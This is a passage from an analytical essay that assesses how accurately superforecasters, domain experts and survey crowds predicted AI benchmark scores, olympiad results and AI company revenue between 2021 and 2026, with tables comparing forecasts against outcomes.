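Prieto considers whether the pattern across categories might mean that AI does surprisingly well on tests while its wider effects arrive more slowly than people expect, but gives reasons to doubt this. One of the computing measures was a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI. Counts of papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines. Pandemic shortages and cryptocurrency mining temporarily raised the price of graphics cards, which caused the largest errors on computing power. Most of the questions also came due before, or very soon after, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

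Evidence from outside the tournament also counts against this reading. A 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence describes a mid-2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers estimated when AI would be able to do various practical tasks. They expected AI to take years to be able to write a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT could do it within months. They underestimated progress on this practical task at about the time Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were making good forecasts for the MATH and MMLU benchmarks.

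When a Metaculus employee asked how far to trust the benchmark finding, Prieto said he was about 80% confident that the crowd had underestimated progress up to then. He did not assume this would continue, because he thought forecasters had probably already learned to expect more. Metaculus then opened a question on whether its crowd would keep underestimating benchmark progress, and warned forecasters that the crowd might overreact to Prieto's findings.

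## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: language benchmarks and olympiad gold

Anyone could join the crowds on Metaculus and Hypermind, so it is hard to tell from their forecasts whether AI experts predict benchmarks better than good generalists do. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited the two groups separately for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and domain experts in roughly equal numbers. Hadshar, who wrote up some of the AI results with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while the institute's posts on X in September 2025 give 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.

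Benchmark scores were a small part of the tournament, which was mainly about the chance that AI, nuclear war, a pandemic or some other cause would kill much or all of humanity by 2100. In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the economist Ezra Karger says that he and the psychologist Philip Tetlock planned the tournament because they could find no systematic survey of such forecasts. Matt Clancy, in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), treats the results as the "gold standard" for estimating the risk of biological catastrophes, but warns that they are not necessarily correct.

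### Private forecasts, then argument

Participants first made their forecasts alone. Superforecasters then discussed their forecasts online with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and everyone could revise. After that, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for another round of argument and revision. Clancy reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, far more than the prizes in Steinhardt's 2021 contest could have paid for.

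The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so on the distant questions they also asked participants to predict each other's answers. The benchmark questions had dates near enough to compare the forecasts with real results.

Karger says persuasion was "largely a wash". The two groups argued for months, but their views mostly did not converge. He recalls some people changing their forecasts after someone pointed out a fact they had overlooked, but people who already held firm views rarely changed their minds.

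The expert figures may be based on very few people, judging by Hadshar's numbers for two other AI questions in the tournament. Only nine AI experts estimated the date of the first broadly capable AI system, compared with at least 32 superforecasters. Five AI experts answered a question about artificial general intelligence.

### How the superforecasters' MATH forecast moved

The participants forecast the best MATH score in 2024. In the first stage, around July 2022, the superforecasters' 95th percentile was 55%, according to *AI forecasting two years in*. Google's Minerva had already scored 50.3% on 30 June. Anyone who knew this and still gave 55% as their 95th percentile would have been 95% sure that the record would rise by less than five points in two years, when it had just risen by 43 points in sixteen months.

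Steinhardt thinks the superforecasters' forecasts were low because they had missed Minerva, perhaps for lack of time. The experts' first forecasts were much higher, but he suspects this was only because they had heard about Minerva before their answers were due. The record passed 55% by May 2023, so the first-stage forecast would have proved too low a year before its target date.

By October the superforecasters had caught up. At least one participant had read Steinhardt's review of the 2021 contest and took it as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". The Metaculus crowd's August 2023 forecast for 2024 had a median of 88.9%. That crowd gave a 25% chance of a score above the superforecasters' new 95th percentile and a 15% chance of a score above 95%, so the superforecasters' 95th percentile must have been between about 89% and 95%.

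In log-odds, the superforecasters' 95th percentile rose by between 1.9 and 2.7, while Minerva had raised the record by 2.6. The revision was therefore about as large as Minerva's improvement, which is what we'd expect if the superforecasters had kept their old ideas about the pace of progress and applied them to the correct starting point. Much of their first error probably came from not knowing the current score.

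The experts' final forecast had a median of 80% and a 95th percentile of 95%. Steinhardt's forecast for 2024, made at about the same time, had almost the same median (80.7%) but a higher 95th percentile (97.5%). Before the 2024 results were in, he used the Metaculus crowd's newer forecast as a stand-in for the outcome. He concluded that the superforecasters' forecasts were probably too low throughout (a location error), and that the experts' were about right in the centre but too narrow at the top (a spread error).

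### What the probabilities measure

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) summarises participants' performance, including the probability each group assigned to the outcome on three language benchmarks and on a question about the International Mathematical Olympiad. The third benchmark, QuALITY, is a multiple-choice test of reading comprehension on passages several thousand words long.

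| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score reached | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These percentages must refer to a range of scores, because a forecast spread smoothly over all possible scores gives almost no probability to any exact one. The institute's summary doesn't define the range, but the natural reading is "a score at least this high". That would put the MATH result at about the 91st percentile of the superforecasters' forecast and the 79th of the experts'.

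The October forecasts allow a rough check of this reading. The experts' median was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%, so by interpolation, a score they gave a 21.4% chance of being reached or beaten would be about 90%. The superforecasters' 95th percentile was between 89% and 95%. A score they gave a 9.3% chance of being reached or beaten should be a little lower than that percentile, so 90% is plausible for them too.

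The check also helps establish which date the forecasts were for. Steinhardt gives 2024, whereas the institute's posts on X give June 2025. A score of about 90% fits mid-2024 but not June 2025, when the record was at least 94.8%, so the forecasters were probably looking less than two years ahead. This is approximate, because the average of many people's probabilities is not quite the same as the probability implied by their average percentiles.

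On this reading, a calibrated forecaster's percentages would be spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and average 50% over many questions. The superforecasters averaged 12.2% on the three benchmarks and the experts 30.0%. If the questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster's three percentages would all be at or below 20.1% less than one time in a hundred, and at or below 43.5% about one time in twelve. The questions aren't independent, but the superforecasters' percentages still look too low, while the evidence that the experts' were too low is weak.

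Both groups gave each of the three benchmark results a probability above 5%, so none was an upper-tail miss. This is a better result than the crowd's in 2021. A safety margin based on the superforecasters' final 95th percentile would have covered all three scores, though only just for MMLU. A margin based on their first-stage forecast for MATH would have fallen far short.

The participants knew that AI forecasts had often been too low. In the team summaries that Hadshar collected, one team remarked that AI in particular domains had progressed "much more rapidly than many expert predictions". Another thought that most of its own members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI". These comments were about longer-range questions than the benchmark scores, but they suggest that knowing about the problem in general was not enough to correct it.

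### Olympiad gold as a date

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each, set over two days. The score needed for a gold medal varies, and in some years four solved problems are enough. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced systems that had reached gold level. Each solved five problems and failed on the sixth.

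The tournament asked in which year AI would first win gold. Faster progress means a higher score but an earlier year, so unexpectedly fast progress falls in the lower tail of a forecast over dates. A forecaster whose 5th percentile was 2028 and who saw gold in 2025 made the same kind of mistake as one whose 95th percentile for a score was too low. The result was the equivalent of an upper-tail miss for the superforecasters, who had given it a 2.3% chance, but not for the experts, who had given it 8.6%.

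Early tallies of questions about when something will happen contain too many cases of surprisingly fast progress, because such questions get an early answer only if the event comes early. If no system had won olympiad gold by mid-2025, that question would still have been open, and the institute could not have included it among the 38. Questions about a score on a fixed date don't have this problem, because they get an answer whether progress is fast or slow. The institute's overall averages for AI, 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts, include the olympiad, so the averages for the three benchmarks alone are a fairer measure of forecasters' bias.

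### Other forecasts of the same medal

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance, had argued about the olympiad in November 2021. Christiano set out their predictions in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that a system built before the contest could win gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave more than 16%, setting aside an existing challenge's requirement that developers publish their system's code before the contest, because that rule could make a prediction count as wrong even if the capability existed.

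| Forecaster | When | Chance of gold by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | 2.3% |
| Christiano | November 2021 | 8% |
| Experts in the tournament | 2022 | 8.6% |
| Yudkowsky | November 2021 | over 16% |
| A commenter under Christiano's post | not stated | 30% |
| Play-money prediction market | early 2022 | 40% to 58% |

The questions behind these numbers had different rules, but the numbers differ too much for wording alone to explain. The market price deserves the least weight. One person moved it from 58% to 40% and complained that the bet would tie up their play money for years, which gives traders little reason to correct a bad price. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a later bet, made with real money against Michael Vassar.

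Christiano also proposed a way to score the result. If Yudkowsky's forecast is treated as exactly 16%, Yudkowsky gave gold twice the probability that Christiano did, so the medal earned him log₂(0.16/0.08), or one bit, of credit. Without a gold medal, Christiano would have earned log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. The second figure is much smaller because both men thought gold unlikely. By the same formula, the medal favours the tournament's experts over its superforecasters by 1.9 bits, or nearly four to one. This is only one event, though, and Christiano himself wrote that neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought about the question very carefully, and that it would be reasonable not to update much.

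He said in advance that losing would be "general evidence my error bars are too narrow", and that he might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. He planned a smaller update if AI won gold without solving the hardest problems, which is roughly what happened. He separately forecast a 4% chance that AI would solve the single hardest problem by 2025. That forecast favored the correct outcome, since both gold-level systems failed on the problem his rules picked out.

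Several commenters thought at the time that 8% was too low. One, who had won a silver medal at the olympiad and later served on the jury of another international contest, argued that existing equation solvers could already handle most of the geometry problems once someone translated them into algebra. He put the chance that AI could solve the easiest combinatorics problems by 2024 at over 50%. Christiano accepted much of this, but expected the other problems to stay out of reach in most years. The commenter's optimism was justified, but developers took a different route from the one he described. The systems that reached gold level in 2025 were language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language.

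### The same people overestimated climate technology

The participants overestimated progress in two technologies for limiting climate change: hydrogen made with renewable electricity, and direct air capture, which uses machines to remove carbon dioxide from the air.

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
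| Carbon dioxide captured, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The superforecasters overestimated carbon capture by a factor of 32 and the experts by a factor of 60. We can't say whether these errors were more surprising than those on AI, because the institute's summary gives medians for the climate questions and probabilities for the AI ones. But the carbon capture errors do rule out general pessimism about technology as an explanation for the superforecasters' errors on AI.

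In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The experts on hydrogen and on language models were mostly different people, so specialists may tend to be optimistic about their own subject. A superforecaster who discounts that optimism will do well only in fields where progress is disappointing.

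A single company can raise a benchmark record by training a better model and publishing the score. Capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year requires somebody to finance and build large plants, and planning and construction can take years. A forecaster who applies the same expectations to both could easily underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate carbon capture.

Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The AI experts' advantage on AI benchmarks therefore disappears in the overall average, and someone who knew only that average would have had no reason to prefer their AI forecasts. Members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or roughly the 3rd percentile.

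The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the short-range questions and their estimates of existential risk, so short-range accuracy does not show whose long-run forecasts to trust either.

### Did simple extrapolation beat the forecasters on AI?

The institute compared the participants' forecasts with a "no-change" forecast, which assumes that a quantity will stay where it is, and a trend forecast, which assumes that it will keep moving at its recent pace. Individual forecasters failed to beat either. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change forecast, but not that it beat the trend forecast.

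This is weaker evidence against the forecasters than it sounds, because many of the 38 questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. If a forecaster gives a nuclear attack a 2% chance and none occurs, a formula that sets the chance at zero scores slightly better, even though the forecaster may have been right to allow for an attack.

The institute's summary doesn't break this comparison down by subject, but the no-change forecast did badly on the benchmarks, because the MATH and MMLU records each rose by about 19 points in the year to June 2023. Its good overall result must have come from other subjects.

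Trend extrapolation is harder to judge because the result depends on when the extrapolation is made and on which scale. Minerva's score abruptly turned a flat MATH trend into a very steep one. Continuing the rise from 6.9% to 50.3% in a straight line would take the score past 100% around the end of 2023. Continuing it in log-odds gives 98% by June 2024, when the record was at most 94.8%. Measured in log-odds, this extrapolation was too high by at least 1.0, while the experts' median of 80% was too low by at most 1.5. If the result was about 90%, judging by the tournament's own percentages, the experts were closer.

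Olympiad gold had hardly any trend to extend, which Christiano gave as a reason the result would be weak evidence about extrapolation as a method. A no-change forecast would have wrongly predicted that AI would still not win gold.

The participants deliberately departed from the trend on at least one AI question. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares their forecasts of spending on the largest AI training runs with estimates by Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimated yearly growth of 34% to 91.4%, while the superforecasters predicted 6.4% to 11% and a broad group of experts, not all of them in AI, predicted 5.7% to 19.5%. Over five years, growth of 11% a year multiplies spending by 1.7, growth of 34% by 4.3, and growth of 91.4% by nearly 26. Some teams argued that the recent increases could not last, that companies were cutting costs, and that a shortage of training data would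 keep models small.

Participants also disagreed about which period to extrapolate from. According to one team's summary, quoted by Hadshar, some members extrapolated from the impressive models of the previous year or two, while others made lower forecasts because many optimistic predictions had failed over some 75 years of AI research.

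## The AI 2025 survey and the AI 2027 scenario: errors in both directions

By the end of 2024, forecasters had several years of surprising maths scores to learn from. AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, then surveyed a crowd already inclined to expect fast progress. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports the survey, which asked respondents to predict the best scores on five benchmarks by 31 December 2025 and included some questions about AI's wider effects. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland advertised it on X, in a newsletter and among people they knew. Lifland is the forecaster who took part in the 2021 contest.

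According to Epoch AI, 73% of respondents had some professional or academic experience of AI, but four in five of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. If enthusiasm about AI inflates forecasts, this group's forecasts should have been too high.

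### Five benchmarks

FrontierMath was one of the five. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning tasks, such as making a piece of code run faster. The starting code scores 0 and an engineer's reference solution scores 1, so a system that beats the engineer's solution scores above 1. In SWE-bench Verified, the system has to fix 500 real problems reported in Python software projects. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, and OSWorld has 369 ordinary computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document.

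| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | Outcome minus forecast, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | not a percentage |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | −0.55 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | +1.03 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +0.57 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.03 |

Two medians were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. Even the Cybench error was about half the size of the 2021 crowd's error on MATH, though that crowd was forecasting a less familiar benchmark.

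Some of these outcomes are less reliable than they look. The RE-Bench score comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks newer models might have scored higher if anyone had tested them. The organisers first put the OSWorld result at 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the error in log-odds. OSWorld's developers had also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the final score isn't quite comparable with the 24.5% that respondents started from.

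### Two FrontierMath forecasts in one

The survey's FrontierMath median combines two poor forecasts, though it looks like the survey's best. In late December, while the survey was still open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the record from 2% to about 24%. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 ranked respondents answered before the announcement and 275 answered after it.

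According to Epoch AI, the early group's median forecast for the end of 2025 was roughly 11%, around 30 points too low. o3 had passed that score before the end of 2024. The later group's median was roughly 51%, around ten points too high. In log-odds, the early group was too low by about 1.75, nearly as much as the 2021 crowd on MATH, and the later group was too high by about 0.4. The combined median was 40% because of how many people happened to answer before and after the news.

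Epoch AI's analyst had made the same mistake as the later group. In May 2025 he expected the score to end the year clearly above 50%, and he still thinks 75% would have been a reasonable forecast at the time. About three-quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level, and he assumed that models would solve most of those before the research-level ones. But difficulty for people was a poor guide to difficulty for models, partly because a model can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument. He also thinks he gave too much weight to o3's sudden jump.

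### What respondents wrote about Cybench and SWE-bench

A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts. On Cybench, many wrote that the tasks were hard but did not work out what score the existing trend implied. Others expected AI companies to keep quiet about high scores, since a model good at hacking competitions might attract regulators' attention. But Anthropic published the top score, with Claude Opus 4.5 solving 32 of the 39 tasks the company ran.

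On SWE-bench Verified, respondents argued that coding suits models trained to reason step by step, and that companies work hard on this benchmark because they advertise their scores on it. They also expected scores to climb quickly to about 90%, because scores on other benchmarks had typically risen quickly after passing the halfway mark.

Epoch AI's analyst considers these arguments broadly right and is slightly puzzled that the score stopped at 80.9%. He doubts that faulty problems explain it, because separate analyses put their share at 5% to 10%. But he also reports that all the models Epoch AI has run had together solved 87% of the problems at least once. To reach the median forecast of 88%, a single system would have had to solve more problems than all of those models combined.

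### Revenue

The survey's largest surprise was the combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Respondents' median forecast was $16 billion, about half the actual figure of $30.4 billion.

Some people may have forecast total revenue for 2025, which would be much lower than the annualised figure for December. But of 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and only two to the whole year. The organisers' starting figure was also annualised, so anyone who multiplied it by an expected growth rate would have reached the same forecast under either reading. Many respondents seem to have extrapolated two- to threefold annual growth, whereas revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

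Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, made the same mistake. She reports on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she had forecast a week before o3, and greatly underestimated revenue, which she predicted would be $17 billion. This is the reverse of the usual view that AI does better on tests than in practical use. It also counts against the idea, which Prieto had considered for the earlier Metaculus questions, that forecasters underestimate benchmarks and overestimate everything else.

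Respondents overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. Their forecasts of OpenAI's own risk ratings had mixed results.

### Wrong starting figures

Several of the errors began with a wrong figure for the current score. The organisers told respondents that the Cybench record was 35%, not knowing that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. On SWE-bench Verified, many respondents started too high. They used o3's reported 71.7%, but OpenAI had allowed the model five attempts at each problem and the survey's rules allowed one. The best eligible score at the end of December was 62%.

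FrontierMath had a similar problem. OpenAI tested o3 itself, but the final result came from Epoch AI's tests, which tend to give lower scores. Epoch AI's best result for o3 was 18.7%. The revenue figure of $4.7 billion included an OpenAI number from August 2024, and a better estimate for the end of that year was $6.4 billion.

We can estimate how much these figures mattered by applying the median's implied growth to the better starting point. The table does this in log-odds for the benchmarks and by multiplication for revenue.

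| Question | Start respondents used | Better start | Median forecast | Forecast from the better start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 35% | 45% | 62% | 71% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 62% | 88% | 83% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath, after o3 | 24% | 18.7% | about 51% | 43% | 40.7% |
| Revenue | $4.7bn | $6.4bn | $16bn | $21.8bn | $30.4bn |

Every correction moves the forecast towards the outcome. The two overestimates nearly disappear, and the two underestimates shrink. This is a rough calculation made in hindsight, and some respondents on SWE-bench Verified started from the original 55%, which would make their expected growth much too fast. Still, it suggests that the later respondents judged the pace of progress on FrontierMath quite well, and that the errors on Cybench and revenue came partly from misjudging the pace.

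The superforecasters of 2022 had also erred by starting from an old MATH score. Checking the current record and the rules used to measure it is probably the easiest way for forecasters to improve.

### How wide were the intervals?

AI Digest's aggregate is the median of the respondents' medians, so it has no 95th percentile for a safety planner to use. But respondents could add an 80% interval, and roughly a third did. Epoch AI reports how many of these intervals contained the outcome.

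| Question | Usable intervals | Share containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| Revenue | 111 | 57.7% |

Across the five benchmarks, about 557 of 684 intervals (81%) contained the outcome. That is almost exactly what calibrated forecasters would achieve, and much better than the very narrow forecasts in the older Metaculus tournament. However, all the intervals for a benchmark are scored against the same outcome, so this is closer to five tests than to 684. The respondents who gave intervals may also have been more careful than those who didn't.

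These figures don't separate high misses from low ones, but the Cybench median was 20 points too low, so most of the 30% of respondents whose intervals missed were presumably too low as well. An 80% interval normally ends at the 90th percentile, so the outcome should exceed its upper limit 10% of the time. The outcome may have exceeded that limit for nearly 30% of respondents on Cybench and about 40% on revenue. Safeguards against AI hacking that relied on these upper limits would have been too weak more often than the forecasters thought.

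### Forecasts that ran far too high

Some smaller groups that forecast after o3 overshot by much more. Fifteen Metaculus forecasters, apparently in early 2025, gave a median of 65.7% for FrontierMath. In log-odds, that was too high by as much as the survey was too low on Cybench. Metaculus later showed an estimate of 42.4% from 22 forecasters, but the question stayed open all year, so they could see new scores as they were published.

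A student group at Harvard forecast the same questions in mid-February 2025, and about ten people answered each one. Metaculus' *Harvard's AI Safety Student Team* (2025) lists medians of 72.5% for FrontierMath and 94.2% for SWE-bench Verified. Both were too high by about 1.3 in log-odds. The group was almost exactly right on Cybench, at 81.2%, and too low on revenue, at $18.2 billion. A wrong starting figure can't explain the FrontierMath error, because the same growth from 18.7% would still have given a forecast of about 66%.

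Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st* (2025) shows that the students' group forecast had a lower quartile of 90.5% and gave a 0.4% chance of a score below 64.6%. A bell curve in log-odds fits these numbers well and puts the actual score of 80.9% at about the 5th percentile. By this estimate, the students gave progress this slow roughly a 5% chance. They were few, and they all forecast within two months of o3's announcement, so their errors are better evidence of how people react to a sudden jump than of how people forecast in general.

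Even before o3, an earlier group of forecasters had been too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. The thirteen forecasters on Metaculus' *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024) gave a median date of September 2025, but no system had reached 90% by the end of that year. Their upper quartile was July 2026, so they had given this outcome at least a 25% chance.

### Grading AI 2027

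The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Lifland, helped run the survey. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what happened.

They express each result as a pace, where 1 means events moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out, and the scenario had a leading company worth $500 billion two months later. OpenAI took about six months to reach that valuation, so its pace was roughly a third.

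Averaged over categories of prediction, progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. At that rate, the takeoff that *AI 2027* places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their preliminary estimate to about 75%. The figure depends on the method of averaging. In the first grading, a plain average of the individual predictions already gave 75%, and their median was 84%.

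The average combines very different results. On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario had a score of 85% by mid-2025, and the best real score was 74.5%. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the scenario's $18 billion. The length of coding task that AI can complete reliably grew at 1.04 times the pace in the group's own model, but only 0.66 times the pace in the curve the group had published, which contained an error.

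The newsletter Second Thoughts objects that the 65% relies heavily on benchmark scores and data centres, which are weak evidence of practical usefulness. It puts the gain in how much AI speeds up AI research, the measure closest to the scenario's plot, at only 17% of the prediction. Lifland and Kokotajlo attribute that shortfall mainly to the starting point, because they now think AI was helping researchers less in early 2025 than they had assumed. Their estimate for the end of 2025 is therefore about the level at which the scenario began.

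### A modal path is not a median

The AI 2027 scenario describes the course of events its authors considered most likely (the mode), not their median forecast. For dates of future inventions, the mode usually comes before the median, because an invention can be decades late but only a few years early. A pace of 65% or 75% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they overestimated progress.

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% in 2030 or later. The most likely single year is 2027, but the median is 2029, and there is a 70% chance that the event comes after 2027. A scenario that places the event in 2027 would probably be too early, even if the forecaster were perfectly calibrated.

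The grading therefore shows that events moved more slowly than one fast scenario, but it can't show that its authors' forecasts were too high. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, makes the same distinction and counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period. He adds that the scenario projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

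### Early signs from 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated the survey in January 2026. Its questions run to the end of December, but some forecasts made alongside it already look low. Cotra's median forecast for the annualised revenue of the same three companies in December 2026 was $110 billion, and her 20th and 80th percentiles were $60 billion and $300 billion. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July.

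Cotra also listed five tasks that she thought AI had an 80% chance of mastering during 2026, and five harder ones that she put at 20%. She checked them in August and judged that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at that year's mathematical olympiad. It had probably made a passable visual novel and had arguably produced mathematics worthy of a top journal, but it was still far from being able to organise a wedding.

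Her probabilities imply that about five of the ten tasks should be done by the end of the year. Three or four were done by mid-August, which fits that fairly well, so her list is weaker evidence of underestimation than her summary suggests. Her forecast of the length of coding tasks is clearer evidence, because by early March she already considered it too low.

Traders may have underestimated 2026 progress on FrontierMath's hardest tier. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31*, a play-money market on one of the survey's questions, dates from when the best score was about 42%. Its prices imply a median of about 68% and a 95th percentile of about 89%, with a 4% chance of 90% or more. OpenAI has since reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra. Lifland still has to rule on the question, whose conditions include a limit on computing costs. If he accepts the score, it will be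 above the traders' 95th percentile, a year after forecasters overestimated progress on the same benchmark.

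## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel: scores expected in 2030 reached by 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited people whom a government might plausibly consult for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whereas the respondents to the AI 2025 survey chose themselves and mostly expected fast progress already. The panel has 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts are computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and researchers at policy organisations. Murphy and colleagues report that the experts spend a median of 44 minutes on each monthly survey. Most of the public group had actively participated in earlier studies, and the institute reweights their answers to match the American population.

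The institute asks experts for their 25th, 50th and 75th percentile forecasts and takes the median answer at each percentile, so "the median expert" below is a composite of several people.

### FrontierMath

In the first survey, in summer 2025, respondents forecast the best score on the first three tiers of FrontierMath. The organisers told them that the record was 19%, set by OpenAI's o4-mini. The table gives the forecasts from Murphy and colleagues' question-by-question appendix, with the results so far.

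| Group and date | 25th | 50th | 75th | Result | Where it lands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, end of 2025 | 23.3% | 31% | 41.3% | 40.7% | about the 74th |
| Public, end of 2025 | 20% | 27% | 35% | 40.7% | above the 75th |
| Experts, end of 2027 | 38% | 55% | 70% | at least 94% | far above the 75th |
| Public, end of 2027 | 28% | 38% | 50% | at least 94% | far above the 75th |
| Experts, end of 2030 | 51.6% | 75% | 93% | at least 94% | just above the 75th |
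| Public, end of 2030 | 36% | 50% | 65% | at least 94% | far above the 75th |

According to Todd, who is on the panel, 94% is the record for September 2026. If the institute accepts that score, it sets a minimum for both later dates. Other results make it believable. Claude Fable 5 had already scored 87% on the same three tiers, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the much harder fourth tier, which is all but one of about forty problems. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of the problems, but that can't explain the score of Claude Fable 5, which is Anthropic's model.

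The experts' forecast for 2025 was reasonably accurate, but their forecast for 2027 looks much worse. A beta distribution fitted to the median expert's three answers gives about a 1% chance of a score of 94% or more by the end of 2027. By this estimate, the result was in the upper tail of the forecast, and it came fifteen months before the deadline. It was less surprising for the panel as a whole than for its median member, because a quarter of the experts gave median forecasts of 70% or higher.

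The same 94% is only just outside the middle half of the median expert's range for 2030, an unremarkable miss. For that year, 23% of the experts gave a median forecast of 90% or more. The typical expert thought a score like this was quite possible but would take several more years.

Experts with high forecasts mostly pointed to the recent pace of progress and to the novelty of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They also noted that answers in mathematics are easy to check, so companies can train a model by rewarding correct ones. Experts with low forecasts cited a shortage of good mathematical training data. Some doubted that companies would keep working on mathematics, and one mathematician was "deeply skeptical of LLMs ever being able to excel at complex math".

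Superforecasters gave similar numbers to the experts, but a simple trend projection was considerably higher. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) projected a score of 70% for the first half of 2026. The median expert gave only a one-in-four chance of exceeding 70% by the end of 2027.

### What the faulty problems did to the scores

The panel made its forecasts before Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath in June 2026, but the 94% is a score on the corrected version.

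In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, and that most of the flags appeared to be valid. A month later, after people had checked the flags, Epoch AI released a new version in which it had corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in the first three tiers, or 43%.

Even a perfect mathematician might have scored only about 67% on the original version if a third of the problems had fatal errors, or 57% if 128 did. The median expert's forecast of 75% for 2030 may therefore have been impossible to reach.

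Nobody on the panel could have known this. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty. In October 2025 it found that at least one model had solved 165 of the 290 problems (57%) in the test runs it had collected. It estimated that repeating the runs indefinitely would not raise the total above 70%. After allowing a generous 10% for faulty problems, it concluded that about 20% of the benchmark was probably beyond the models available then.

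The correction undermines that conclusion. If a third or more of the problems were faulty, almost none of them can have been sound but too hard for the models. Epoch AI had also given GPT-5 a hundred more attempts at each of ten problems that no model had ever solved, and it solved none. Several of those ten may have had the wrong answer on file, so the failures are weaker evidence of difficulty than they first seemed.

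The table gives a rough conversion between the two versions. Its ranges assume that 33% to 43% of the original problems were unsolvable, that the repaired problems are about as hard as the others, and that models never matched a wrong answer by luck.

| Record | On the original problems | On sound problems |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, as shown to the panel | 19% | roughly 28% to 33% |
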